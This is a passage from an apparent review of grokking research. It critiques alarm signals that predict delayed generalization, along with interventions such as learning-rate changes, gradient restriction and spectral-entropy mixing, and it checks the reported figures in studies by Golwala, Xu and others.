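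Golwala concedes that the figure measures steps saved, not successful stops, but suggests that a better-tuned waiting period could save more. It couldn't do so and still produce networks that generalize, because grokking here means passing 95% held-out accuracy, and a network stopped before then is below 95%. A fixed waiting period long enough for all five runs would be 2,000 steps, and the average run would then train for about 1,000 steps after grokking. Since the alarm already uses labelled held-out examples, it would be simpler to stop when accuracy on those examples is high enough.

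Stopping at an alarm makes more sense for a researcher who wants to know whether a setting groks and doesn't need the trained network. But this requires a precise alarm. In the pruning example, a researcher who stopped all 59 runs with an alarm and recorded them as grokking would be wrong about 35.

### Changing the settings at the alarm

Wang and colleagues tested whether halving the learning rate when their alarm sounds helps a network grok. They compared this with halving it at step 4,000 and at a random step, running each strategy 10 times with a weight decay of 1. None of the strategies reliably sped up grokking. One of the 10 alarm-triggered runs failed to grok, while all the other runs grokked.

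This is weak evidence that acting on the alarm is harmful. If one of the 30 runs was going to fail by chance, it had a one in three probability of being in the alarm group. The comparison also favored the fixed-step group, because its change came an average of 773 steps after grokking, too late to prevent it. In other experiments, smaller learning rates delayed grokking, so the alarm group's earlier change might simply have delayed grokking in one run past its step limit.

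In an experiment that made random changes to the weights, one network never recovered from a change made near the transition, while the residual was high. But another never recovered from a change made early in training, while the residual was low, so the alarm doesn't identify every moment when changing the weights is risky.

In experiments on modular multiplication with three seeds, Golwala made larger changes when the class-distance alarm sounded. The learning rate started at 0.001 and the weight decay at 1.

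| Change at the alarm | Grokking step for each seed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,400, 4,800, 5,500 | 5,567 |
| Learning rate × 5 | 5,200, 4,400, 5,100 | 4,900 |
| Weight decay × 3 | 5,600, 4,500, 4,900 | 5,000 |
| Both increases | 5,300, 4,500, 5,200 | 5,000 |
| Learning rate ÷ 10 | 14,000 for one seed, no grokking by step 20,000 for two | not defined |
| Weight decay ÷ 10 | 15,900, 14,400, 18,500 | 16,267 |

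For a given seed, the alarm came at the same step in every row, so the runs were probably identical up to that point. Each altered run can therefore be compared fairly with the unaltered run for the same seed. All nine runs with increases grokked earlier, by 300 to 1,200 steps. But an alteration can only save steps after the alarm, and there were just 900 of these on average.

The delays are suspiciously large. Golwala reports that each change lasted only 500 steps, but reducing weight decay for that long should not delay grokking by about 10,000 steps. A permanent reduction would explain the results better, because weight decay that is ten times weaker takes roughly ten times as long to shrink the weights by the same amount.

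Golwala argues that this ability to speed up or delay grokking suggests that the class-distance ratio tracks a condition that generalization depends on. But learning rate and weight decay affect grokking time even when they are set at the start, without looking at the ratio. An increase at step 3,000 might have saved more, so showing that the alarm picks a good moment would require runs with the same change at another step, as in Wang and colleagues' test.

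### Pushing the weights and restricting their movement

Xu intervened on the weights to test whether the rising commutator defect plays a part in grokking. Xu did not wait for an alarm before intervening. On modular arithmetic, the interventions started at step 500, soon after memorization.

During ordinary training, the weights moved mostly along a few main directions. Xu found 16 of these from an earlier run, then trained again while weakening the part of the gradient outside them. Weakening it by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing it entirely prevented grokking in all 12 runs. For comparison, Xu repeated this with 16 random directions. Weakening the part of the gradient outside these had almost no effect, but removing it entirely also prevented grokking.

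Xu concludes that the network needs movement outside the main directions and that the delays are specific to those directions. The first conclusion is reasonable but unsurprising, because a network with about 290,000 weights can't do much if it moves in only 16 directions. The second rests on a weak comparison with random directions. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so weakening the rest of it is nearly the same as shrinking the whole gradient. The optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels that change because it divides each gradient by its recent size.

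Xu also tried to speed up grokking by repeatedly pushing the weights along the direction in which the results of the two orders of gradient steps differ. The pushes were 50 to 500 times as long as a gradient step. All 27 runs grokked at about step 3,200, no earlier than without the pushes. Random pushes made no difference either.

The results were different on SCAN, the command-translation task, and on the Dyck brackets task. The table gives the grokking steps that Xu reports.

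| Change | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 to 17,500 | 2,900 |
| One large push along the direction of disagreement | did not grok | 1,500 |
| Repeated noise at right angles to the gradient | 8,500 | about 40% earlier |
| Restricting the gradient to the main directions | 28,500 | 4,500 |
| Penalty on gradient outside the main directions | did not grok | delayed |

Xu describes the noise run on SCAN as about 32% faster than the fastest unaltered run. But the noise run grokked at step 8,500 and the fastest unaltered run at step 9,500, so the speed-up was only 11%. Xu also describes the restricted run as 2.3 times slower than the fastest unaltered run, when it was three times slower. Both of Xu's figures fit a comparison run that grokked at about step 12,500, which may have been the middle one of the three unaltered runs.

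Even the 11% is doubtful. The three unaltered SCAN networks in the earlier table had the same learning rate, and all of them grokked by step 7,200, sooner than the network with added noise. Xu doesn't explain why the unaltered runs in the intervention experiment were so much slower. Until we know, the noise run is not good evidence that a larger defect speeds up grokking on SCAN.

The single push had a much larger effect on Dyck, where it moved grokking from step 2,900 to step 1,500. The time without the push matches one of Xu's earlier runs, in which the network first reached 95% accuracy at step 600 but did not stay above 98% until step 2,900. If this was the same run, the push may have made accuracy stable sooner without making the network generalize any earlier. Grokking was slower under restriction, at step 4,500, but this is also within the range of 2,900 to 7,500 steps for Xu's unaltered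 runs with different seeds.

### What an intervention can show about a signal

An alarm signal can reliably predict grokking without causing it, and experiments that try to speed up or delay grokking test for causes. So neither Xu's finding that the pushes had no effect on arithmetic nor the speed-up on Dyck shows whether the defect is a good predictor.

If preventing a change in the network also prevents grokking, the change may be necessary for grokking. An alarm that detects it should then sound on most grokking runs if its threshold is low enough. We still wouldn't know how often the alarm sounds falsely, because the same change may also happen in runs that never grok.

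*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses *spectral entropy* as its signal, which measures how evenly a network's activations vary across all directions. It is 1 when they vary equally in every direction and 0 when they vary in only one. In all 10 runs on modular arithmetic, it fell below about 0.61 before grokking, with an average lead of 1,020 steps.

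They then mixed the network's internal representations during training to stop the entropy from falling, which delayed grokking by an average of 5,020 steps. In a second experiment, they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of ordinary runs. The delay grew to 8,304 steps among the 28 of 30 runs that grokked within 50,000 steps, so a change in the norm can't explain it. But mixing may also damage the features the network needs to generalize, which alone could cause a delay.

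Even if the fall in entropy is necessary for grokking, it isn't sufficient. Truong and colleagues found that simple feed-forward networks showed the same fall without grokking. An entropy threshold would therefore trigger false alarms on those networks, and the mixing experiments could not have revealed this.

A quantity can strongly affect grokking and still fail as an alarm, as the weight norm did on Howe's altered digit runs. Any alarm that triggers a change in settings could also fail, because the changed run no longer resembles the runs used to choose the threshold, and later readings of the signal may mean something else.

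Acting on every alarm also makes it impossible to check whether the alarms were right, because nobody sees what would have happened without the change. A researcher could instead choose at random, at each alarm, whether to change the settings or leave the run alone. The unchanged runs would show how often alarms are correct and how long grokking takes after them, and comparing the two groups would show whether the change helps. A third group, given the same change at a step chosen without the alarm, would show whether the timing matters. In Golwala's eight unaltered runs, the grokking step had a standard deviation of about 470 steps. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 14 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 500-step speed-up.
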